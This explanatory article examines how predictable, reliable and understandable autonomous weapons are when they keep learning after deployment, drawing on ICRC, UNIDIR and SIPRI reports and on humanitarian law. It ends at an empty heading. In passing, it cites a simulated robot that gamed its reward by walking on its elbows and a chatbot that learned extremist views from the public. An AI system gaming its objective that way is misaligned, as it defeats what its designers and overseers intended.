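# Predictability, reliability and understandability of autonomous weapons that keep learning in use

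## Autonomous weapons and learning after activation

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated by a person, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, mostly against missiles, radars and warships. Some newer ones contain machine-learning software, which could in principle keep changing after the weapon enters service. If it did, the weapon a commander launches would differ somewhat from the one engineers tested. Engineers, lawyers and diplomats disagree about how well anyone could predict what such a weapon would do, and about whether limits on its learning would make enough of a difference.

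### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definition above is close to the one used by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes and strengthens the law of war. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper the ICRC first published in October 2025, uses "without human intervention" to mean that information from the weapon's surroundings triggers the strike. The weapon's sensors measure heat, movement, shape, speed, sound or radar signals. The weapon strikes when the readings match a target profile, a generalised description such as the shape or heat signature of a type of military vehicle.

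Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view and say that the US Department of Defense, Human Rights Watch and many scholars hold it. It is broad enough to include landmines, which need no computer. It excludes drones that only steer themselves, drones that lock on to a target a person has already picked, and software that only advises a commander.

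States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose expert group on these weapons works by consensus. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed in September 2026 on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. However, a conference in November 2026 did not produce a mandate for treaty talks because the US and Russia opposed it, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

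A warship's close-in defence gun is about the simplest modern example. When its radar detects something approaching with the speed and course of an anti-ship missile, the system aims the gun and fires, often with too little time for a person to approve each burst. The target profile consists of a few measurable quantities, and few things other than missiles fit it. A sailor supervises and can stop the firing.

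A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until its sensors find a match, then dives into it. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) classes the Israeli Harpy, which has been in service since the late 1980s and homes in on radar emissions, among older weapons that behave predictably because their tracking functions are simple. The paper contrasts it with the Russian Lancet, which has been widely used in Ukraine and "reportedly" includes AI-based targeting. That caution is reasonable because outsiders rarely get to see the software. If a munition of this type does recognise vehicles with a trained model, its target profile is contained in a very large set of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them which shapes will set the weapon off, whereas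 an engineer can write down a radar frequency.

With both weapons, the user knows less than a rifleman about what the weapon will strike, where and when. For example, an officer might send a loitering munition to hunt troop carriers along ten kilometres of road for half an hour. The officer sets the target type, area, duration and perhaps the number of strikes, but events after launch determine whether a carrier appears, which one it is, where it is and what is beside it. In *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Bruun (2024) explains that users lack this knowledge because the environment partly triggers the force, so people make parts of the decision further in advance than with other weapons.

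How much this uncertainty matters depends on the setting. According to the ICRC, most autonomous weapons today are used where there are no civilians or where barriers keep them out. Many are fixed in place, and a human operator watches almost all of them in real time. Around a warship on the open sea, it matters little if the operator doesn't know exactly when the weapon will fire. The ICRC is more worried by the current trend towards mobile weapons, a wider range of targets and use in places where the surroundings change quickly.

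### How a model gets its behaviour

A machine-learning model is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. A camera image goes in as a grid of brightness values, which the parameters weight and combine to produce a score for each category, such as "tank" or "lorry". At the start of training the parameters are arbitrary, so the scores are useless. Developers then feed in training data, for instance thousands of images that people have labelled, and measure how far each score is from the label. An automatic procedure shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. One step is θ′ = θ − η∇L, where θ stands for the parameters, L for the error, ∇L for the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η for a small number that sets the size of the step.

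A good score on the training images proves little, because a model can simply memorise them. Developers therefore usually split the data at random, train the model on one part and test it on the other, as Colijn and Podar (2025) describe in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The score on the held-out part estimates how well the model will do on new images of the same kind.

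That estimate is useful on a battlefield only if conditions there resemble the test data and the model in use is the same one that was tested.

The first condition often fails even without learning in use. Colijn and Podar point out that accuracy decays when the world changes and nobody retrains the model, for example when an army changes its uniforms. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025) similarly warn that a system which meets its criteria in a desert cannot be assumed to do equally well in snow. Such failures are an argument for letting weapons adapt, so the choice between a fixed model and one that changes is less one-sided than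 it first looks.

Learning in use breaks the second condition, since the tested model and the fielded model drift apart.

### Fixed models, retraining and learning in use

A fixed model's parameters do not change while the weapon is in use, but the weapon can still respond to events. For example, the software in a ship's gun revises its estimate of a missile's position many times a second, always using the same rule that engineers tested. If the model fails in an unfamiliar place, it will tend to keep failing there in the same way, which gives investigators a consistent failure to study.

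In retraining, engineers collect recordings from earlier missions, label them, train a new model, test it and install it. The model stays fixed during any single mission. The weapon's behaviour may differ a good deal from last month's, but it changes only when a new model is installed, so somebody has the chance to examine that model before it is used, though in wartime they may not examine it well.

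Learning in use removes that pause. The system changes its own parameters using data it encounters after fielding or activation, perhaps by the same arithmetic as in the laboratory but under worse conditions. *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (2026), a proposal not specifically about weapons, says that no curator selects the examples, nothing balances the categories, and the machine has only the computing power it carries. In the laboratory a person has labelled the image "tank", but on a battlefield nobody may ever confirm what the vehicle was. The system then has to learn from its own guesses or from some indirect sign of success, and a wrong guess can become the basis for the next one. The enemy also supplies part of the data and can put out decoys.

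Engineers also call learning after activation "online" or "in situ" learning, and some scholars include it in the definition of an autonomous weapon. Under the definition that Taddeo and Blanchard published in 2022, for example, an autonomous weapon must be able to change its own internal states and may also be able to change its "transition rules", the rules that take it from one state to the next. Lundgren and Wood object that a weapon which learns in real time almost certainly could not go through the testing that armed forces need before they field it, so a definition that requires such learning would prejudge the debate against autonomous weapons.

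Critics are right that the definition of "learning in use" should stay neutral, but their objection is too broad. It would also cover a gun that updates its estimate of a missile's position, which changes only an internal state. Navies have tested and fielded such guns for years. Testing becomes difficult when the rules the weapon follows change, so "learning in use" here means only a change in parameters.

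The public evidence for the three arrangements is uneven. Fixed models, together with older weapons that follow hand-written rules, appear to be the norm. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe conventional autonomous weapons as typically rule-based and non-adaptive, and the proposal *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* is motivated by the claim that current models cannot grow once deployed. Machine learning is already in use at the front. Kakissis (2026), in *Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield*, reports on a Ukrainian company that fits attack drones with AI image recognition. Such a drone falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon if a pilot picks the target and the software only tracks it.

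Developers are also training drone software on large amounts of recent combat data. Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs holds more than five million annotated battlefield frames, drawn mainly from the country's battle-management system, according to Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*. In September 2026 Britain became the first foreign country to gain access to the platform. Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset* describes a Russian defence ministry service that gives developers data on the combat use of drones. Some of this work probably reaches drones already with their units. But Livingstone does not report how often new models replace old ones in the field or what tests they pass first, and both details matter for predictability. Ukraine releases its data only after a delay, so this cycle of data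 collection and retraining runs at a human pace.

As of late 2026, there is no well-documented public case of a fielded weapon that learns in use. This is weak evidence that none exists, because weapon software is secret and a video of a strike does not show whether the weapon's parameters changed beforehand. Persi Paoli and colleagues write that AI systems are adaptive and that their performance may change with new data, which could describe either a model that updates itself or a fixed model operating in unfamiliar terrain. Claims about "adaptive" or "learning" weapons can be ambiguous in the same way.

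### What users need to know, and what the law asks of them

Reliability is how rarely a system fails at its task under stated conditions. Predictability is how well people can anticipate the system's performance, its particular actions and their consequences. UNIDIR's 2020 report on the subject covers predictability in much more detail. Understandability is how well a given person can grasp why the system does what it does.

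Predictability, reliability and understandability matter legally because international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict and protects civilians, places its duties on people, and a commander cannot transfer them to a machine. The ICRC interprets IHL as requiring anyone who activates an autonomous weapon to be satisfied beforehand that every strike it might make, across the whole area and period of its operation, would be lawful. Three rules on attacks are the most relevant here.

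The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A tank is a military objective by its nature, but a requisitioned civilian lorry is one only while it serves the enemy, so a target profile that matches lorries carries a much higher risk of striking civilian objects than one that matches tanks.

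Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Attackers must make this comparison in advance, which is hard when they do not know where a strike will fall or who will be nearby.

The principle of precautions requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians and to do everything feasible to verify targets and limit incidental harm. The duty continues after launch. If it becomes apparent that a target is civilian, or that the harm would be excessive, attackers must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack.

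States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must also carry out a legal review of each new weapon to determine whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The review depends on what reviewers can learn about the weapon at the time. The ICRC argues that a weapon whose functioning changes after activation may be inherently unlawful because its user cannot foresee its effects.

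That argument is strongest against a system that can change in any direction, but engineers could build something narrower. A loitering munition might adjust its steering to wind and wear while its target recognition stays frozen. Its parameters might change only within a range that engineers had tested in full. A run-time monitor, a simple and separately tested component, might override the learning part whenever it left set limits. The *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* design partly follows this approach. Its perception, reasoning and action modules stay frozen once they leave the laboratory, and a separate memory stores whatever is new. Confining change to one component does not by itself limit what the whole system does, since a single new entry in that memory could be a new kind of target.

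Bounded learning is learning within limits that people have set and tested in advance. If a weapon learned this way, nobody could say exactly what its parameters were on a given day. Could its users still know enough about what it would and would not do for it to count as predictable?

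## UNIDIR's 2020 report on predictability and understandability

Whether a weapon with bounded learning could count as predictable depends partly on what "predictable" means, and in 2020 the word had no settled meaning in the debate on autonomous weapons. That September, during a week of CCW meetings on these weapons in Geneva, UNIDIR published a study that tried to supply one, *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020). The study starts from a demand that few people would dispute, that an AI system should do what we expect it to do, and for intelligible reasons. In its press release for the study, *Mystery Machines* (2020), UNIDIR noted "significant ambiguity" about when a system meets that demand, and said it was unclear how anyone could measure or enforce the right threshold.

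Arthur Holland Michel was an associate researcher at UNIDIR and had earlier founded a centre for the study of drones at Bard College. The "black box" in his report's title is a system in which people can see the inputs and outputs but not the process that turns one into the other.

### Three senses of predictability

Holland Michel defines predictability as the "extent to which a system's outputs or effects can be anticipated" and separates three senses. Technical predictability is how consistent a system's performance is with its performance in testing or earlier use. Operational predictability is how far people can anticipate its individual actions in a particular place. Predictability of effects is how far they can anticipate the consequences of using it. In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) use the technical and operational senses to study 24 loitering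 munitions and explain his reasoning on both.

An officer might send a munition to hunt troop carriers along ten kilometres of road. Technical predictability concerns whether the munition will recognise carriers about as often as it did in trials. Operational predictability concerns which carrier it will attack, when, and how it will respond to one half hidden under a bridge. The effects include whether the burning carrier harms people nearby and whether the wreck blocks the road to a hospital.

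Technical predictability means consistent performance, so a weapon that performs badly can still be highly predictable. A munition that misses four targets in ten in every trial is unreliable, but its users know how often it will miss. Reliability and predictability, which the ICRC usually names together, therefore need separate measurements.

A system can also be consistent overall while its individual actions remain hard to predict. A strong chess program consistently beats human champions, yet an ordinary player watching it cannot predict its next move. Similarly, if a munition recognises nine carriers in ten in every set of trials, an officer can use that rate to estimate how many carriers a large number of munitions would find. The rate is much less useful for predicting whether one munition will recognise a particular carrier under a camouflage net at dusk, and it is no use for predicting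 whether that carrier will be on the road at all.

Holland Michel regards this kind of uncertainty as "particularly inherent" in systems built to handle many kinds of input in complex, changing surroundings. People have trouble anticipating what such a system will encounter. They may also have trouble anticipating how it will respond, because it can reach its goal in ways that are "not necessarily logical or reasonable by human standards". He is referring especially to learning-based systems, which include fixed models that stopped learning in the laboratory. If he is right, much operational unpredictability comes with the abilities that make armies want these weapons, and more testing will not remove it.

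Bode and Watts accept that war has always been unpredictable, citing Clausewitz on friction and chance, but they argue that automated and AI technologies add new uncertainties about when, where and against whom armed forces use force. The unpredictability of war is a good reason not to demand perfect foresight. It is a weaker defence of a particular weapon, because commanders have always had to guess what the enemy would do but could usually predict what their own shells would do.

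How much operational unpredictability matters depends on the weapon's effects. A warship's crew on the open sea doesn't need to foresee each burst from its defensive gun as long as it can foresee the limits of all of them. In a town, knowing those limits is not enough, because a strike fifty metres further along the street may have different consequences. Proportionality depends directly on predictability of effects and only indirectly on the other two senses of predictability.

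### What makes a system harder to predict

According to Bode and Watts, Holland Michel says predictability depends mainly on how complex the task and environment are and how many systems interact. The adversary's behaviour and the operator's understanding of the system also affect it.

The task matters because designers cannot foresee every output a system will produce or every obstacle it will encounter. A system that homes in on a radar emission is less likely to behave unexpectedly than one instructed to find armoured vehicles, a category with blurred edges that the system has to resolve in some way. The environment matters too. Bode and Watts quote the campaign group Article 36, which calls predictability "more fundamentally" a feature of the interaction between a technology and its surroundings than of the technology alone. On that view, no weapon is predictable in itself, and a test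 certificate is incomplete unless it names a place and a set of conditions.

Interaction is the least obvious of the three. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), which summarises the institute's work for the CCW expert group, describes how hidden interactions within a weapon, or between it and other systems, can create unintended feedback loops. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand consider these interactions more likely where machine learning is involved. They also insist on treating a weapon as a "system of systems" that includes sensors, moving parts and control screens as well as algorithms. A smear on a lens can change what a munition does without changing its model's parameters.

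Duration affects predictability through the other factors. A munition that circles for six hours encounters more situations than one that circles for ten minutes, and the scene the officer studied before launch has more time to change. If the munition also learns in flight, a longer flight means more updates.

Holland Michel writes that a machine-learning system that adjusts itself during a mission may be harder to predict because it "may acquire new unanticipated behaviours that have not been tested". He also reports that the technique was gaining favour as a way to keep improving performance and to allow autonomous operation in complex environments.

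The new behaviours are a problem, he argues, because nobody has tested them. The problem would therefore seem to shrink if engineers had tested every state the system could reach by learning, which is the hope behind bounded learning. How realistic that is depends on the number of states. A steering controller with two adjustable numbers, each of which can take ten values, has a hundred possible states, and engineers can flight-test them all. Ten such numbers give ten billion states, and an image recogniser may have millions of parameters. For anything that large, engineers would have to test a sample and then prove, or assume, that the untested states behave like the tested ones near them.

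Reading a system's code is not a reliable way to find problems. Spazian and colleagues cite a 2016 UNIDIR study on a widely trusted safeguard, software code that its human designers can inspect and alter. According to the study, it was unclear how well this safeguard would prevent hidden interactions in highly autonomous systems, "particularly those employing self-optimization routines". If a system learns in use, the parameters that determine most of its behaviour may change while its code stays exactly as the designers wrote it.

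### Understandability

Spazian and colleagues, drawing on Holland Michel's study, conclude that predictability and understandability are neither fixed nor universally measurable, because both depend on outside factors such as the environment and the person's capacity to understand the system. The same recognition system may be fairly clear to the engineer who trained it, but hard to understand for the officer who launches the weapon and harder still for a lawyer who has a week to review it.

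Spazian and colleagues describe human control over force as the work of a chain of actors, from political leaders and developers to commanders, operators and advisers. These actors need to understand different things. An engineer wants to know which features of an image most affect the score. An operator does not need this, but does need to know that the munition confuses troop carriers with fuel lorries in heavy rain. Familiarity with the munition does not always bring understanding, because an operator who has only seen it succeed may form a confident but mistaken theory of how it works.

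Engineers have built tools to help, called "explainable AI". One common type produces a heat map of an image. The software covers one small patch at a time, records how far the model's score for "tank" falls, and colours the patches that made the most difference. If the map highlights the snow around the tank but not the turret, the model is relying on the wrong cue and will probably fail where there is no snow.

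Such a tool cannot show what the model does with those patches, or how it will treat the next picture. Explanations also simplify, because a complete account of millions of multiplications would be as hard to follow as the model itself. Users cannot easily tell whether an explanation has left out something that matters. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), which takes up Holland Michel's description of the black box, holds that explainable models can be just as functionally opaque as models without explanations. That seems right for an operator who has seconds to decide, but too harsh for engineers, who can compare hundreds of heat maps before any launch.

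The same work argues that opaque systems are likely to bring "necessary unpredictability", since nobody can have complete confidence in how they will behave. It recommends a trust-based framework of training and use, in which people act as handlers of AI systems. The recommendation is more persuasive than the argument for it. Nobody can have complete confidence in any weapon, and people often predict the behaviour of things they cannot explain. A police dog's handler, for example, can predict how the dog will behave after watching it in hundreds of searches, without knowing anything about its neurons.

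Predictability can in this way partly substitute for understanding. If a munition has encountered the same kind of vehicle in the same kind of terrain a thousand times, its record is a decent guide to the next encounter even if nobody knows how it works. Understanding can likewise substitute for a missing record. Someone who knows that a munition recognises vehicles by the heat of their engines can predict, without any trials, that it will fail to recognise a tank that has stood in the cold all night.

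A performance record and an understanding of the mechanism can't fully replace each other. A record is of little use in conditions it doesn't cover, which are common in war, and investigators can't use a record of good performance to find out what went wrong in a bad strike. An officer who understands the mechanism knows that cold tanks are a weak point, but not how often the munition will miss them.

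### Setting the level that each use requires

Holland Michel describes why predictability and understandability are needed before, during and after a system's use. Before use, testers and legal reviewers must judge whether the weapon will behave lawfully in the conditions its users intend it for. During use, an operator must decide whether to launch the attack and whether to call it off. Afterwards, according to Spazian and colleagues, investigators need to establish why the system acted as it did, whether those responsible reasonably anticipated the effects, and whether they took reasonable steps to avoid undue harm.

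No single required level of predictability and understandability could suit all three stages, let alone all weapons. A munition that targets radars in an empty desert can be fairly hard for its operator to understand without much danger to civilians, but one that targets vehicles near a market cannot. Holland Michel offers guidance on testing, training and standards instead of a figure. *UNIDIR New Report on the Predictability and Understandability in Military AI* lists his five recommendations, most of which concern how to determine the level required. States should adopt a common vocabulary for the two qualities, look at civilian work on the same problem, and study the factors that determine how much of each quality a use requires. They should also develop standardised metrics to grade both, and assess whether testing and training could give users a robust understanding of AI while allowing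 for its unpredictability.

The report's call for standardised metrics is in some tension with its finding that neither predictability nor understandability is universally measurable. The two are compatible if every grade states the conditions under which it holds, for example "recognises type-A vehicles nine times in ten, in dry open country, as operated by a crew with forty hours of training". Such a grade would be clumsy but useful. For a weapon that learns in use, the grade would also need a date or version number, and somebody would have to decide how much the weapon may change before the grade lapses.

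Training has the same problem, because operators learn how the weapon behaved when the instructors wrote the course. Armies already handle new software versions by issuing notes or calling crews back for instruction. But if a weapon changes between sorties, operators will have no notes on the change.

### What learning in use does to each property

Holland Michel says that a system that adjusts itself during a mission may pick up behaviours that nobody has tested or anticipated. Three specific consequences follow from his definitions, but they are inferences and do not rest on measurements of weapons.

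Learning in use makes a weapon less technically predictable because the weapon changes after it is tested. The test results may still be a good approximation of its behaviour, but nobody can tell how good without testing it again.

The weapon's actions also depend on a history that its user has not seen. Two identical munitions may leave the factory and spend a month with different units, one over farmland and the other over a port. An officer who borrows the one that flew over the port from a neighbouring unit would need to know where it had been to anticipate what it will do. If the model were fixed, both munitions would treat the same image the same way.

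As the weapon learns, the operator's understanding of it goes out of date. This reduces understandability even if the weapon is no more complicated than before, because the operator still understands the old version rather than the one in use.

All this can happen while the overall figure improves, as an invented example shows. Suppose a loitering munition can fly home when it finds no target, and it adjusts its own recognition software after every flight. Testers try it on 100 military vehicles, 80 of type A and 20 of type B, and again on the same mix after a month in the field.

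| | Type A recognised | Type B recognised | All targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 74 of 80 (92.5%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 92 of 100 (92%) |
| After learning | 80 of 80 (100%) | 15 of 20 (75%) | 95 of 100 (95%) |

The average has gone up by three points, but recognition of type B has fallen from 90% to 75%. If the munition meets four type-A vehicles for every type-B vehicle, most of the corrections to its parameters come from type A. Recognising six more type-A vehicles and three fewer type-B vehicles reduces the total error, so the learning procedure has worked as its designers intended. Researchers have measured such effects in real models.

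Whether the munition is now better depends on the mix of vehicles where it is used next. If p is the share of type-B vehicles among the targets, the overall recognition rate was 0.925(1 − p) + 0.90p before learning and is 1.00(1 − p) + 0.75p afterwards. The two rates are equal when p is one third, and above that the new version is worse. In a sector where half the vehicles are type B, the old version would have recognised about 91% of all vehicles, and the new version recognises under 88%. A test on the original mix would show an improvement wherever the munition was used next.

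The operator is in a worse position than the table suggests. Before the month began, an operator could rightly believe that the munition was about equally good against both types. Suppose an operator who still believes this sends two munitions after one type-B vehicle. If misses are independent, the operator would expect both to miss one time in a hundred, but after learning, both miss about one time in sixteen. The actual rate is probably higher, since two munitions that have learned from similar data will tend to overlook the same vehicles. The operator's belief became wrong because the weapon changed, not because of anything the operator did.

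Testers might not notice the change even if they looked at each type separately, because twenty vehicles is a small sample. If the two versions were equally good at type B and each faced a fresh set of twenty, the newer version would have at least five of the seven misses about one time in five by chance. A careful tester could reasonably attribute the drop to luck and pass the weapon. To find out whether the drop was real, the tester would need many more type-B vehicles, and examples are hardest to find for the types a weapon rarely meets.

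The table also omits the figure that matters most for civilians, which is how many civilian vehicles the munition mistook for targets. It counts only the military vehicles that the munition recognised. Software can reach 100% on type A by learning what type A looks like, or by learning to accept anything of roughly that shape, including delivery lorries. Only a test on civilian vehicles would show which of these had happened.

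A rule that recognition must not fall below 85% for any vehicle type would have caught the drop in type B, which a rule about the average would have missed. However, a munition in the field cannot check such a rule because it has no independent information about what each vehicle was. Someone would have to test the munition between flights, which would bring back much of the delay that learning in use is supposed to avoid.

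Learning in use also makes it harder to substitute predictability for understanding, or the reverse. With a fixed model, an officer who lacks one can often rely on the other. Learning can make both the record of past performance and the officer's knowledge of the mechanism out of date at the same time, since both describe the earlier parameters. Confining learning to one component would preserve part of each. If the munition could adjust its steering but always recognised vehicles by engine heat, the officer would still know that it has trouble recognising cold tanks.

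After a mistaken strike by a munition with a fixed model, investigators can run the recorded images through another munition of the same version and see how it responds. A munition that has been learning has no exact copy, and the strike may well destroy its parameters. Unless it saved or transmitted them beforehand, investigators cannot rerun the decision.

### UNIDIR's work since 2020

UNIDIR has since focused less on defining the terms and more on why systems fail, especially because of problems with data. In *Known Unknowns*, Holland Michel (2021) argues that autonomous systems cannot always be expected to perform as well in real use as they did in testing, and that some of their failures will be inevitable and impossible to anticipate. He calls these failures "known unknowns" because users can be certain that some will occur without knowing which. When the study came out, he told UNIDIR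 that autonomous systems are unique among complex weapons because their failure modes are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Unique" may be too strong, since ordinary missiles also fail in ways that surprise their makers. However, those missiles usually miss or fail to explode, while a malfunctioning autonomous weapon may accurately hit the wrong target.

Spazian and colleagues list the most common data problems as incomplete data, low-quality data, false data, and a mismatch between the data a system was developed on and the data it encounters in use. A munition that learns from the place where it is operating may reduce the mismatch, but it is also likely to take in more incomplete, low-quality and false data.

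UNIDIR's statements differ in how firmly they treat unpredictability as inherent in autonomous weapons. In announcing an event on the subject, UNIDIR asked to what extent some unpredictability is likely to be inherent in any complex autonomous weapon. Spazian and colleagues treat the question as settled when they refer to the "inherently unpredictable and uninterpretable character of autonomous weapons". That claim is too strong. It is hard to reconcile with their own conclusion that predictability depends on the user and the environment, and a naval gun on the open sea is a counterexample.

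According to the report, it may be impossible to hold people responsible for a technical fault that nobody could specifically have anticipated. But everyone knows that autonomous systems fail, and that knowledge may itself be a reason to anticipate harm. A commander who chose to field a weapon that learns in use would find it harder to argue that a failure was unforeseeable, because the weapon was going to change, even though the particular change might be unpredictable.

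UNIDIR's later work covers AI in security more broadly. Puscas (2023), in *AI and International Security*, sets out a taxonomy of AI risks as groundwork for confidence-building measures between states. *AI in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli et al., 2025), published five years after Holland Michel's study, still warns of the "black box" nature of AI systems. It adds that poor, scarce or biased data may lead to unpredictable outcomes, including violations of international law.

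The institute's findings about limits are the most relevant to bounded learning. Spazian and colleagues judge that weapons which carry out every step of a mission autonomously are in all likelihood neither technically feasible, militarily desirable nor legally permissible. They think "constrained degrees of autonomy" in specific tasks and under specific conditions could be feasible and lawful if states apply the law strictly over the weapon's whole life cycle. They are less confident about technical safeguards, which may not be fully effective and may introduce new risks. For instance, backup measures can make a system more complex or encourage operators to trust it when they should be checking it. A run-time monitor that guards a learning component could cause both problems, so its value depends on whether it is simple enough for users to know exactly when it will step in.

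## ICRC and SIPRI, 2019 to 2021: reliability, predictability and limits on use

UNIDIR's study was mainly about how well people can understand a weapon. Between 2019 and 2021, the ICRC and SIPRI published three reports that dealt more with what people can do when their understanding is incomplete. They largely proposed restricting where, when and against what the weapon operates. Some of those restrictions would work just as well on a weapon that keeps learning in use, but others depend on its model not changing.

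### Reliability and two senses of predictability

In June 2018 the ICRC invited specialists in AI and robotics to Geneva to see what it could learn about controlling weapons from civilian machines such as autopilots, factory robots and self-driving cars. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) combines their discussion with further research. It defines reliability as how consistently a weapon functions as intended, in effect a measure of how often it fails. Predictability is knowledge of how the weapon will function in any given circumstances of use, including the resulting effects.

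The ICRC then distinguishes two senses of predictability. The narrow sense is knowing how a system carries out its task, and the broad sense is knowing the outcome of activating the weapon in a particular situation.

A good anti-personnel mine is reliable because it always explodes when something above a certain weight presses on it. It is also predictable in the narrow sense, because the rule it follows is known. But nobody knows who will step on it, or when, and the ICRC connects this broad unpredictability with the civilian casualties that led states to ban such mines in 1997. A loitering munition that homes in on radar has the same problem. It may find the right signal every time, but its user does not know which radar it will hit or who lives nearby.

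The ICRC adds that a weapon can be predictable and still fail often. Suppose a munition can attack only the single radar on an uninhabited island, and a faulty fuse stops one in four from exploding. The user knows the target, the place and the reach of the blast, and can compensate for the fault by launching several munitions. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one of three explodes is 1 − (1/4)³, or about 98%. Launching more would not help the user of the reliable munition over a city, because that user lacks information about the city.

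Both senses of predictability can be defined using the formula y = f(x, θ), where x is what the sensors pick up, θ is the model's parameters and y is what the weapon does. Narrow predictability means knowing the rule f and its parameters. Broad predictability also requires knowing x in advance and what y will do to the people nearby. A mine's rule is trivial, so the only difficulty is foreseeing x. With a large trained model, x is no easier to foresee, and the rule is also hard to know. The ICRC essentially concludes that every autonomous weapon is somewhat unpredictable in the broad sense because its surroundings trigger it, and that machine learning adds unpredictability in the narrow sense.

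### What the ICRC wrote about learning after deployment

According to the ICRC, developers of most civilian applications finish training a model before they deploy it, because combining the two stages "leads to increased errors and failure". Some algorithms keep learning after deployment, and the ICRC writes that this "online learning" adds further complexity and unpredictability.

Its one example is a Microsoft chatbot from 2016 that soon began expressing extremist views. The example is relevant to war because hostile strangers supply part of the data in both cases. However, the chatbot learned from the public with few effective limits, so its failure is evidence against open-ended learning but provides little evidence about learning within tested bounds.

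When a system learns in use, the parameters θ in the formula depend on its earlier inputs, so tomorrow's θ is a function of today's θ and whatever the sensors pick up today. People who don't know the surroundings therefore can't be sure what rule a learning weapon will follow or what the outcome will be, whereas with a mine only the outcome is uncertain.

The ICRC is most pessimistic about reinforcement learning, in which developers set a goal and the algorithm finds a strategy by trial and error. It compares the process to a drop of water landing on an unfamiliar mountain. An observer can predict that the water will reach the lake below but not which way it will run. In one simulation, researchers rewarded a six-legged robot for walking with as little foot contact with the ground as possible, and it learned to flip over and walk on its elbows.

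Both illustrations concern learning in general, and the robot learned in a simulator, where unexpected behaviour does little harm. The mountain example suggests that learning would be tolerable if every route down were harmless, because nobody would need to predict which one the water took. A weapon's "route" includes whatever it strikes on the way, so engineers would have to show that every route is acceptable, beyond showing that the weapon usually reaches its goal. The ICRC says that such systems may do a task in unforeseen ways but "will not suddenly undertake a completely different task".

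In 2019, the ICRC concluded that machine learning would bring "inherent unpredictability by design" to autonomous weapons, and doubted whether machine learning could ever lawfully control the selection and attack of targets. This objection applied even to models frozen before use, though learning in use strengthened it. In its later legal position, the ICRC singled out weapons whose functioning changes in use.

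### Three kinds of control

The ICRC's report also proposed limiting a weapon's task, surroundings, operating time and area as a partial remedy. The ICRC and SIPRI worked out this proposal in detail in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), which drew on a two-day workshop in Stockholm. Under its standard, users must have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in the place where they use it, and must exercise their own judgement and intent over the use of force.

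Some experts at the workshop thought that more sophisticated weapons would eventually need less human control during an attack. Others thought that the law requires human judgement however good the technology becomes. In practice, both groups accepted three kinds of control.

Controls on the weapon's "parameters of use" are limits that people set on a mission. They cover the type of target, the narrowness of the target profile, the area and duration of the operation, and the type and number of munitions. They also include fail-safes that stop, recall or destroy the weapon if it strays outside its limits or malfunctions. These controls compensate for unpredictability by reducing the number of things that can trigger a strike and leaving less time for the scene to change. If a profile matches only objects that are military by nature, such as warships or incoming missiles, the user may reasonably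 assume that any match is a lawful target.

Controls on the environment keep civilians and the weapon apart. Armed forces declare exclusion zones at sea and in the air, and put up barriers and warning signs on land. These measures do little to reduce the chance of a mistaken strike, but they reduce the number of people it could hurt. They can also fail badly. Boulanin and colleagues point out that fences and signs around minefields proved ineffective at protecting civilians.

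Control through human–machine interaction means people supervise the weapon after launch and can veto a strike, take over or switch the weapon off. It compensates for what the planners did not foresee. Supervisors need an accurate picture of the situation, enough time to act and a working link to the weapon.

Participants tested the framework on fictional weapons on land, at sea and in the air. They varied the presence of civilians, the target profile, the sensors and the degree of reliance on machine learning, and found that no single mix of controls was likely to suit every case. When one kind of control is weak, the others must be stricter. For instance, if an enemy can jam the radio link, operators may lose the ability to supervise the weapon mid-mission, so it needs tight limits on targets and a fail-safe before launch.

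Boulanin and colleagues write that others have called weapons "unpredictable by design" if they use machine learning to adapt how they select and attack targets after activation. They ask whether the user of such a weapon could be reasonably certain how it would function, but do not answer directly. Elsewhere they mention excluding all systems based on AI or machine learning as one measure that ethical concerns might justify. Such a rule would ban weapons whose learning in use is bounded, but it would also ban every weapon with a fixed image recogniser.

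They are more definite about what users need to understand. A user must know enough to predict how a system will operate and what the foreseeable consequences are, but does not need deep knowledge of its inner workings. Shallow knowledge becomes dangerous when a system fails. Pilots have crashed aircraft partly because of what engineers call "automation surprise", when the automation does something the pilots cannot explain.

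### Foreseeing, administering and tracing

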